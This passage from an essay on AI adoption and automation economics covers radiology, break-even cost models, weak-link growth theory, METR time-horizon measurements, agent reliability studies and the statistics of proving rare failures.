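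AI as Normal Technology reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. People had to pick such a model from a menu. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 arrived in 2025 and chose the model automatically. The menu had evidently kept many people from using an ability they already had access to, which favours OpenAI's account over Evans's. Evans could fairly reply that these users had not asked for longer reasoning and may not have valued it. Still, the episode shows that low use of a feature is poor evidence that the feature doesn't work.

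### Amodei's answer to Patel

In February 2026 Patel put his view of diffusion to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that diffusion is "very real" and is not only a matter of the models' limitations. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a developer can set up very easily. Even so, he said, individual programmers and young start-ups adopt each new product many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers have to approve it and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Executives then have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers have to work out how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

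Big firms and start-ups use the same product, so a difference in the machine's ability can't explain the delay at big firms. The work may differ somewhat, since a big firm's old and tangled code could be harder for a model than a start-up's. But the approvals Amodei lists would take time however good the model was.

Amodei sells AI, so he has reason to blame slow sales on his customers' procedures. But he has also acted on that belief in a way that could hurt his business. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead. He said that if it bought enough for revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, and revenue then grew only fivefold, it would go bankrupt. He therefore bought less than he would have if he had expected customers to adopt the technology at once.

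He expects a short delay, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect one lasting decades. He calls diffusion fast "but not infinitely fast", and points to Anthropic's revenue, which grew from about $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and then to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years, or conceivably five, to follow the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

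Amodei also rejected the part of the friction view that Patel most objects to, the claim that the abilities are already there and only diffusion stands in the way. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he said, and added that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. He named a missing ability that was blocking deployment, reliable use of an ordinary computer screen. Amodei and Patel disagree about how long a large company takes to adopt a good tool, but they agree that in early 2026 no machine could do everything a skilled office worker does.

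### Radiology

Radiologists interpret medical scans, and their work looks ideal for automation because the images are digital and the questions are often well defined. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that a program called CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 2017, and that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 700 radiology models. Yet it also reports that in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places for radiologists, whose average income had reached $520,000.

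The strongest evidence of what AI can achieve comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first estimated the risk in each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent scans of low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and advised the radiologists on what the scans showed.

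With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening catches:

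with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Women without cancer were no more likely to get a false alarm. Roughly two thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra detections, and the rest from the fall in interval cancers, which was too small to be statistically significant. Some of the extra detections could be tumours that would never have caused harm, but most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

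The trial shows that software can take over most of the second reader's work. It is much weaker evidence that software could replace the first reader, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. American clinics normally use only one reader, so they have no second reader for software to replace.

American medicine has adopted such tools quickly before. The FDA approved an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010, Mousa reports, they were using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that those with the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies but detected no more cancer. With law and payment in its favour, the software spread through most of the profession in about a decade despite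 performing poorly.

### Which obstacles would better software remove?

Mousa gives several reasons why today's software has not replaced radiologists. It helps to sort them by whether they would still apply if the software read every image perfectly.

Some of the obstacles to automating radiology are limits of the machine. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Most models also detect only one condition in one type of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day. Narayanan's slides suggest that the projected growth in radiologists' jobs does not seem to reflect anything radiologists are known to do better than AI. Mousa's evidence counts strongly against that, at least for the models in use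 up to 2025.

The FDA's rules are partly a test of ability. If a company's software assists a doctor, the company must show only that the software performs as well as tools already on the market. If the software is to work alone, the company must also show that it will refuse any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or lies outside its competence. IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, is one of the few products to have passed. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it refers the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Perfect software would pass this test, after some delay. The rule that a company must seek fresh approval each time it retrains its model is closer to a purely legal obstacle, because it keeps hospitals on older versions even when the new one is better.

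Some hospital managers think that regulation is now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" at once. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* disputes this. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim by David Lubarsky, the head of another hospital network, that AI is correct 99.97 percent of the time when reading essentially negative scans of low-risk patients. But a program that called every scan normal would get 100 percent of the negative ones right. To know whether it could do without the radiologist, a hospital would also need to know how many diseased scans the software calls normal.

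Insurance is harder to classify. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that more than 38 percent of American radiologists in a 2024 survey had faced a malpractice suit. Mousa found that malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, sells a clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers fear that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. That worry is reasonable, but a blanket exclusion applies equally to good and bad software, and to that extent it is a friction. The maker of IDx-DR avoided this problem by promising to pay for damages caused by the software's errors if the clinic follows the instructions. Other companies could do the same if they trusted their products enough, so their reluctance is some evidence about how reliable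 those products are.

The last obstacle is that many radiologists do more than read images. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors, taught trainees and sometimes spoke to patients. The figure is old, and one of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. For those who do have the wider job, perfect image-reading software would still do only part of it. No machine can do their whole job, and changing the law would not produce one.

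Even if software read every scan, hospitals might not need fewer radiologists. A department that no longer had to read images would need 64 percent of its present staff. But if the radiologists' other duties grow in step with the number of scans, a 56 percent rise in scans would fully occupy the present staff again, since 1 / 0.64 is about 1.56. Between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images and doctors got results sooner, imaging per insured American patient rose by 60 percent.

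## The case that full automation often does not pay

A village clinic that takes ten X-rays a day might have no reason to buy software that reads them, even if the software were perfect and the clinic could get every permit and insurance policy it needed. The software could still cost more than the doctor's time it saves. Supporters of the cost view think a lot of work is like this, so they reject the first premise of the argument from incentives, that a machine as good as a competent person would be hugely profitable.

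### What users and developers want

The firm that uses a machine and the company that develops it have different incentives. The user wants its own work done cheaply. A hotel laundry that buys a towel-folding machine gains nothing if the machine can also fold shirts, so it would not pay extra for that ability. The developer does gain from generality, because it can spread one development cost over laundries, hospitals and clothes shops.

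Users therefore tend to buy narrow machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the examples of the combine harvester, which replaces dozens of farm workers, and the robots that weld and paint in car plants. Farmers accept that a combine harvester is useful only for harvesting.

Users can also change the surroundings until a simple machine is enough, which was one of Autor's two ways around Polanyi's paradox. Until the 1950s, gangs of dockers moved most sacks, barrels and crates on and off ships piece by piece. Shipping companies then put the cargo into steel containers of standard sizes, which a crane at any port could lift by the corners, so they did not need a machine that could handle cargo of every shape as a docker did. Some online grocers have changed their warehouses in a similar way. They keep goods in identical bins stacked beneath a grid of rails,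 and wheeled robots run along the rails and pull up the right bin. A person often still takes the item out of the bin, and somebody still has to pack the shipping container.

A general machine has to compete with these arrangements as well as with people. A humanoid robot that could swing a scythe would lose to a combine harvester. General machines would be left with work too varied or too thinly spread for anyone to have built a special machine. That may still be an enormous market, so developers have good reason to pursue it. But because owners of factories and warehouses mostly would not want general machines, their absence there is weak evidence about what anyone can build. The fact that no developer has one for sale is stronger evidence.

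### The break-even volume

Whether a machine pays for its user depends on how much work the user has for it. Let F be the machine's fixed cost per year and V the number of items it processes in a year. For each item, let h be the cost of having a person do it, r the cost of running the machine, and c the verification cost. The machine pays if

F < V × (h − r − c).

Suppose an insurer is considering software to process claim forms. The software costs $500,000 to set up and lasts five years, so the fixed cost F is $100,000 a year. A clerk costs $8 a form. The software costs $4 a form, including $1 to run it and $3 for a person to check the result. The insurer therefore saves $4 a form and needs 100,000 / 4 = 25,000 forms a year to break even. With only 10,000 forms, it would lose $60,000 a year by automating.

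Cheaper checking would greatly reduce the number of forms the insurer needs to break even. If checking cost $1 a form, that number would be about 17,000. If it cost $7, the insurer would never break even, because each form would cost as much as it does with a clerk.

The calculation above also assumes that the software can process every form. In practice it will leave some to the clerks, and *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating organisations' internal reviews, points out that a high success rate on routine cases does not show whether the leftover cases cost more than average. Suppose the software tries every form but passes 10 percent back to the clerks. If these are ordinary forms that cost $8 each to process, the average saving falls from $4 to $3.20 per form, and the break-even point rises to about 31,000 forms a year. If they are complicated claims that cost $30 each, the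 average saving falls to $1, and the insurer needs 100,000 forms a year to break even.

### A study of computer vision

Many studies of AI and jobs count how much work is "exposed", meaning that a machine might be able to do it. McKinsey, for example, estimates that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of working hours in the United States, Europe and Latin America. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the work exposed to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, would be worth automating.

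"Beyond AI Exposure" used a US government database of occupations to identify about 420 tasks that depend on looking at something, such as inspecting goods for damage. People who knew each job said how accurate a worker had to be. The study used their answers to estimate how much data and computing an equally accurate system would need, then added the cost of engineers. It compared the total over five years with what firms were paying people to do the task.

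Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking that the ingredients are good. A perfect inspection system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, but they estimate that the engineering would cost $1.765 million to set up and nearly $243,000 a year to maintain.

"Beyond AI Exposure" concluded that if each firm had to build its own systems, only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks exposed to AI would be for tasks worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could do each task for the whole country, the figure would rise from 23 to 88 percent. The main obstacle was therefore that the work was spread among firms too small to pay for their own systems.

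The engineering costs came from a single case study of a forecasting system, not a vision system. Even so, cutting those costs by four fifths would have raised the 23 percent to 33 percent at most. In a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and only a small team of engineers, the share was still 49 percent.

In a follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model firms that can automate part of a task. Accuracy becomes steadily more expensive to improve. For a simple two-way classification, they estimate that four times the data, five times the training and a model twenty times as large would raise the share of labour saved only from 80 to 91 percent. A firm may therefore do best to automate only part of the task and leave the hard cases to people. When each firm builds its own systems, they find that tasks worth automating account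 for about 11 percent of the exposed wages, and tasks worth automating fully account for only 2.4 percent.

Li and colleagues infer that partial automation will often be permanent, but their other results suggest otherwise. If the whole economy shared one system for each task, full automation would be the cheapest choice for 95.8 percent of the exposed wages. They treat this as an upper limit, and Svanberg and colleagues had already warned that firms are slow to join shared platforms and reluctant to share their data. Still, the figures suggest that partial automation lasts mainly where each firm has to build its own system.

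Fewer firms have to do that now, so both sets of percentages are best treated as historical. The survey behind the follow-up dates from late 2023, and its experiments used models with at most 88 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues note that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" on reasonably complex tasks. They left such models out because most industrial vision tasks are simple.

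General models have moved much of the fixed cost from the user to the developer. A baker can now photograph a tray of raspberries and ask a chatbot whether they have gone mouldy. The subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, and requires no engineers. But the bakery doesn't save its $14,000, because somebody still has to hold the phone over every tray. To save that time, it would need cameras in the right places and some way of moving the ingredients past them.

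Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would displace specialised ones. They described a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and thought no outside developer would have the data. A manufacturer can now show a general model its catalogue and the customer's photograph and get an answer without training anything, though it still has to find out how often the answer is right. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises their 2024 study, predicted a burst of automation where it already paid, then a slower phase in which automating other tasks would require new business models or large falls in cost. General models have already brought much of that fall in cost for work that needs only a picture and a judgement.

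### Weak links

A machine can also pay for itself on one step but do little for the whole job. Suppose a consultant needs ten hours to write a report, and software can do eight of those hours' work instantly. The consultant can now write five times as many reports, but improving the software's part won't raise that number, because each report still takes two hours of the consultant's time. In general, if the output needs every step, automating a share s of the working time multiplies output by at most 1 / (1 − s).

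*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory where a robot took over the soldering of motor cables. The researchers calculated that this stage of production could handle 81 to 99 percent more motors in the same time. But the stage had taken up only about a tenth of the 53 minutes needed to make a motor, so the factory's total output would rise by about 5 percent. Even an infinitely fast robot would raise it by at most about 11 percent.

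The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known theory of such bottlenecks in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His model assumes that making a product takes many steps, that multiplying the qualities of the steps gives the quality of the whole, and that a firm cannot make up for one bad step by doing more of another. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole succeeds only about 60 percent of the time.

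In the model, improving one step is worth more when the other steps are more reliable. Raising one step's success rate from 80 to 100 percent adds 10 percentage points to the success rate of the whole task if the other nine steps all succeed together half the time, and 20 points if they never fail. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Autor applies this to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

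*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better. The model predicts that partial automation can raise workers' pay, and that studies which simply add up a job's AI-exposed tasks will overstate how many people AI displaces. It also predicts that firms may automate several tasks at once, even if machines improve gradually.

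A small improvement in a machine can suddenly eliminate a whole job. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the result is worth $100 multiplied by the quality of each task. A worker costs $9 and does a task perfectly, at a quality of 1, if it is their only one. A machine costs almost nothing and can do either task at a quality of 0.89. Together they earn the firm 100 × 0.89 − 9 = $80, while the machine alone would earn 100 × 0.89 × 0.89 = $79.21, so the firm keeps the worker. If the machine's quality rises to 0.91, the pair would earn $82 and the machine alone $82.81, so the firm no longer keeps the worker. Just before that point, nobody could have told from the worker's employment how close the machine was to replacing them.

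Whether automation pays also depends on the order of the steps. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, assume that every step is necessary and that a firm can give AI a run of consecutive steps. If AI can do the first three of six steps, the work changes hands once. If it can do only the first, third and fifth, the work changes hands five times, and somebody may have to check it each time. A firm can even profit from giving AI a step that a person does better, because this keeps the run unbroken. In their data, firms are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for the neighbouring ones. According to *Workflows and Automation*, automating a few tasks may also add little because workers keep doing some of the tasks a machine could do, as the practice makes them better at the rest.

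### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks weak links will also slow AI's effect on national income. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

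Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that every task is essential and that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is less than one. This number measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it were one or more, an unlimited supply of a single task could make total output unlimited. Below one, the scarce tasks always hold output down. If machines could do without limit the tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

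(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The table shows the resulting rise in GDP for two cases. The first covers all the work that software now does, which accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. The second covers half of all human labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti use the second case as a rough stand-in for everything a remote worker could do on a computer.

| σ | All software work | Half of all labour |
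|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited machine labour for all desk work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. If automation continues as it has in the past, they project that annual growth will rise from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines improved across the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes would explode around 2060.

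These figures are much less certain than the formula makes them look. As the table shows, they depend heavily on σ, which economists have to estimate from economies in which machines could not do most desk work. The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed. But the consultant could spend the eight hours saved on more reports, and if machines took over half of all labour, many of the people displaced would presumably move to the work that remained scarce. Output would then rise by more than the table suggests, although Jones and Tonetti's longer projections do let workers move. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links. A rival model by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances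 quickly enough.

Weak links explain why machines with most of a worker's abilities might earn modest sums, but they don't explain well why nobody sells a machine with all of them. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the large gains arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so a developer who could automate the last few would have a very valuable product. On this point, the models support the premise that full automation would pay, which the cost view rejects.

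### What a high cost of adaptation shows

Supporters of the capability view also have a good reply to the argument about set-up costs. After being shown round an unfamiliar kitchen, a new baker can soon spot a bad egg, so the bakery does not need to spend $1.765 million preparing for him. A truly general machine would need no more preparation than he does. If a firm has to collect thousands of photographs and hire engineers before a machine can do the same task, it is paying to make up for the machine's poor generalisation, and the high cost is itself evidence of a missing ability.

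Recent history supports this reply. As models became more general, the cost of adapting AI to a new task involving text or images fell sharply, as we would expect if much of that cost had come from making up for a lack of generality.

But the reply applies only to costs that a competent newcomer would avoid. Suppose the insurer spends $300,000 of its $500,000 on collecting examples and training the software, and the other $200,000 on scanners and computers. A general machine would avoid the $300,000, which would reduce the fixed cost to $40,000 a year and the break-even point from 25,000 forms a year to 10,000. An insurer with 15,000 forms a year therefore keeps its clerks because the software is not general enough, while one with 5,000 would keep them even if it were.

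Hardware is the clearest case where high costs can prevent automation for reasons other than weak software. A robot needs motors and a robotaxi needs sensors, however good the software is. If the price of a robot arm fell by 90 percent, many firms would automate more work even though the machines had gained no ability. But weak software can also add to hardware costs, because better software might manage with cheaper hardware. One test is to have a person do the job by controlling a cheap robot remotely. If that works, the cheap hardware is good enough, and a firm that has to buy an expensive robot pays more partly because the software is weak.

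Another way to test whether cost is the obstacle is to compare countries with different wages. If firms automate trucking in rich countries but not in poor ones with similar roads and rules, the machines evidently work, and firms in the poor countries keep human drivers because they cost less than the machines.

Computing power can also be too expensive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes two situations in which people might keep their work. If computing power is limited, they can keep it even if machines could do it, because automating it would use too much of that power. If computing power is unlimited, they keep it only if no amount of computing could automate some essential physical task.

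The $3 the insurer spends checking each form is harder to classify. The insurer would check a new clerk's forms too, but probably only for the first few months.

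## Whether unreliability is a limit of capability or a cost of use

By the time the insurer stops checking a new clerk's forms, the clerk has shown that serious mistakes are rare and has learned to take doubtful forms to a supervisor. Suppose the software gets 95 percent of forms right on its first day and still does a year later. It gets 500 out of 10,000 forms wrong, and unless something identifies those 500, a person has to check all 10,000.

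On the capability view, this software can't do the clerk's job, because the job includes getting nearly every form right without supervision. On the cost view, the software can process the forms, but the insurer has to pay for checking. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what the insurer needs. If the software lacks an ability, the insurer needs better software, whereas a cheaper check or a longer record of good work would be enough if the only problem is the cost of checking.

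### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how they fail as work gets longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. This length indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

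METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and a working loop, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

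1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's (2026) estimate of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

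A model with a 27-hour time horizon may still be unable to do three days of an employee's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The people METR timed were also new to the project, as a new contractor would be. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of an automatic test. The November update included some work that calls for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

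The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a model with an estimated horizon of 27 hours would really have one of 12 or 62 hours.

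Failing "half the time" can also include two different kinds of failure. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It evidently lacked something required for the tasks it always failed. It could do the tasks with mixed results, but not dependably, and the capability and cost views differ in how they describe these tasks.

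### From half the time to nearly always

Few firms would leave a machine alone with work that it gets wrong half the time, so what they need to know is how short a task must be before the machine almost always succeeds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

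2^(−t/h).

An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work, but only a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. An agent with a 27-hour horizon reaches 90 percent success only on tasks of about 4.1 hours or less, and 99 percent only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, cuts that length to about a tenth.

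These numbers are only an illustration, because METR fits a different curve and Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord describes the analysis by Gus Hamilton that changed his mind in February 2026. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the probability of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k). The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most.

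The table applies all three curves to a 27-hour horizon. For METR's curve, it sets β to 1, which makes the 80 percent horizon a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. METR measured about the same ratio in early 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model it had tested.

| Success rate needed | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
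| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curves are constructed to match at 50 percent, but they differ by a factor of 16 at 99 percent. Hamilton's data were not enough to determine which was right, and Ord concluded that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them, saying that it would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

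Shortening the task may not help much either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty hardly rose with length for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. So if a model gets 95 percent of half-hour tasks right and a firm divides its work into five-minute pieces, the model might get little more than 95 percent of the pieces right.

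Hamilton's result could arise even if agents don't become safer as they get further into a task. It could occur if some tasks were much riskier per minute than others and the risk within each task were constant. Agents would fail the risky tasks even when these were short, so success would fall quickly at first. The successes on long tasks would come mostly from the safer kind, so the curve would then flatten. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve can occur even when risk rises during every task.

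Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models, using a task whose steps could be scored separately. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the instructions. If real work behaves the same way, multiplying together an agent's success rates on short pieces will overstate its chance of completing a long project.

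### Whether accuracy brings reliability

A success rate does not show which tasks an agent will fail, or how badly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues at Princeton tried to measure these separately. They divided reliability into consistency (whether repeated attempts turn out the same way), robustness (whether the agent handles reworded instructions and faulty tools), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does).

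They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The 165 tasks in GAIA required agents to search the web and work with files. τ-bench simulated an airline's customer service, where agents could change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers dropped 24 of its 50 tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent tried every task five times, and again with reworded instructions and deliberately broken tools.

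Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules and handled broken tools well, but many still made mistakes when someone rephrased a request, and they often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

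The consistency result is less discouraging than it sounds, because average consistency can stay flat while agents make real progress. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, one that succeeds 80 percent of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds 95 percent of the time scores 0.81. This is a sensible way to score consistency, but an agent that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it becomes more useful and less consistent.

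The findings on confidence matter more for the insurer. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that they are right about 80 percent of the time when they report 80 percent confidence. But software that reported 95 percent confidence on every form, and was right on 95 percent of them, would be perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding which forms to check. To help, it has to report lower confidence on the forms it gets wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has not noticeably improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

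The cost of checking depends heavily on how well the software can tell which of its forms are wrong. If it got 500 of 10,000 forms wrong and its confidence perfectly separated those from the rest, a person would need to check only those 500, and the average cost of checking would fall from $3 a form to 15 cents. If its confidence were no better than chance, the 500 forms it was least sure of would include only about 25 of the wrong ones. A second model could do the checking, but only if it could tell good work from bad, which automated judges often can't.

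Later evidence from inside AI companies suggests that reliability on ordinary work is far below what benchmarks imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolated 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with data on agents' real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation was 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap exists because the extrapolation was too high, since METR's own November figure is 27 hours at only 50 percent success. But even the 6.8 hours in the table above is more than 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would count unfairly against the agents. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of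 six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### The price of proving that failures are rare

For some work, a machine has to fail so rarely that nobody can quickly check whether it is reliable enough. The standard example is *Driving to safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

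Let λ be the number of deaths per mile. If every mile carries the same small risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − λ)^n ≈ e^(−λn).

To be 95 percent confident that the cars are no worse than people, we need a distance so long that cars exactly as dangerous as people would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

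A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the cars would need about 435 million miles for the same confidence. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would fail the 275-million-mile test 19 times out of 20, and even cars ten times safer would fail it about a quarter of the time. Proving that cars are modestly safer than human drivers takes many more miles, in some cases hundreds of billions by Kalra and Paddock's estimates. They concluded that test-driving could not demonstrate safety before companies put the cars on sale.

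The calculation assumes we know nothing about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher calls this unrealistic, because anyone building such a car would take precautions that give some grounds for confidence before testing. Test miles then add to that confidence. But he accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Changes to the car or its use complicate the reasoning, since miles driven with last year's software are weaker evidence about this year's.

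The same mathematics applies to office work. To show with 95 percent confidence that a disastrous error happens less than once in N cases, a firm needs about 3N cases without one. An insurer that processes 10,000 forms a year and can tolerate one disaster in 1,000 would have to check 3,000 forms, which would take less than four months and cost $9,000. After that it could reasonably stop checking, as it would with the clerk. If it could tolerate only one disaster in a million, it would have to check 3 million forms, which would take 300 years.

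The insurer doesn't have to gather all the evidence itself, because many firms can use identical software and pool their records. Waymo, which already reports far fewer crashes than human drivers have, collects its evidence while carrying paying passengers. Human drivers can't pool their records this way, because one person's safe miles are weak evidence of how another will drive.

### What a fallible person has that a machine may lack

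A licensing authority can test a new driver for less than an hour because long experience has shown that people who pass mostly drive tolerably well. It doesn't require 275 million miles of driving as evidence of safety, which would take a person more than 18,000 years at 15,000 miles a year. Automated cars face a stricter standard, partly because people tend to fail in familiar ways, whereas an automated car that handles a test route perfectly may still fail in a situation that any learner could handle.

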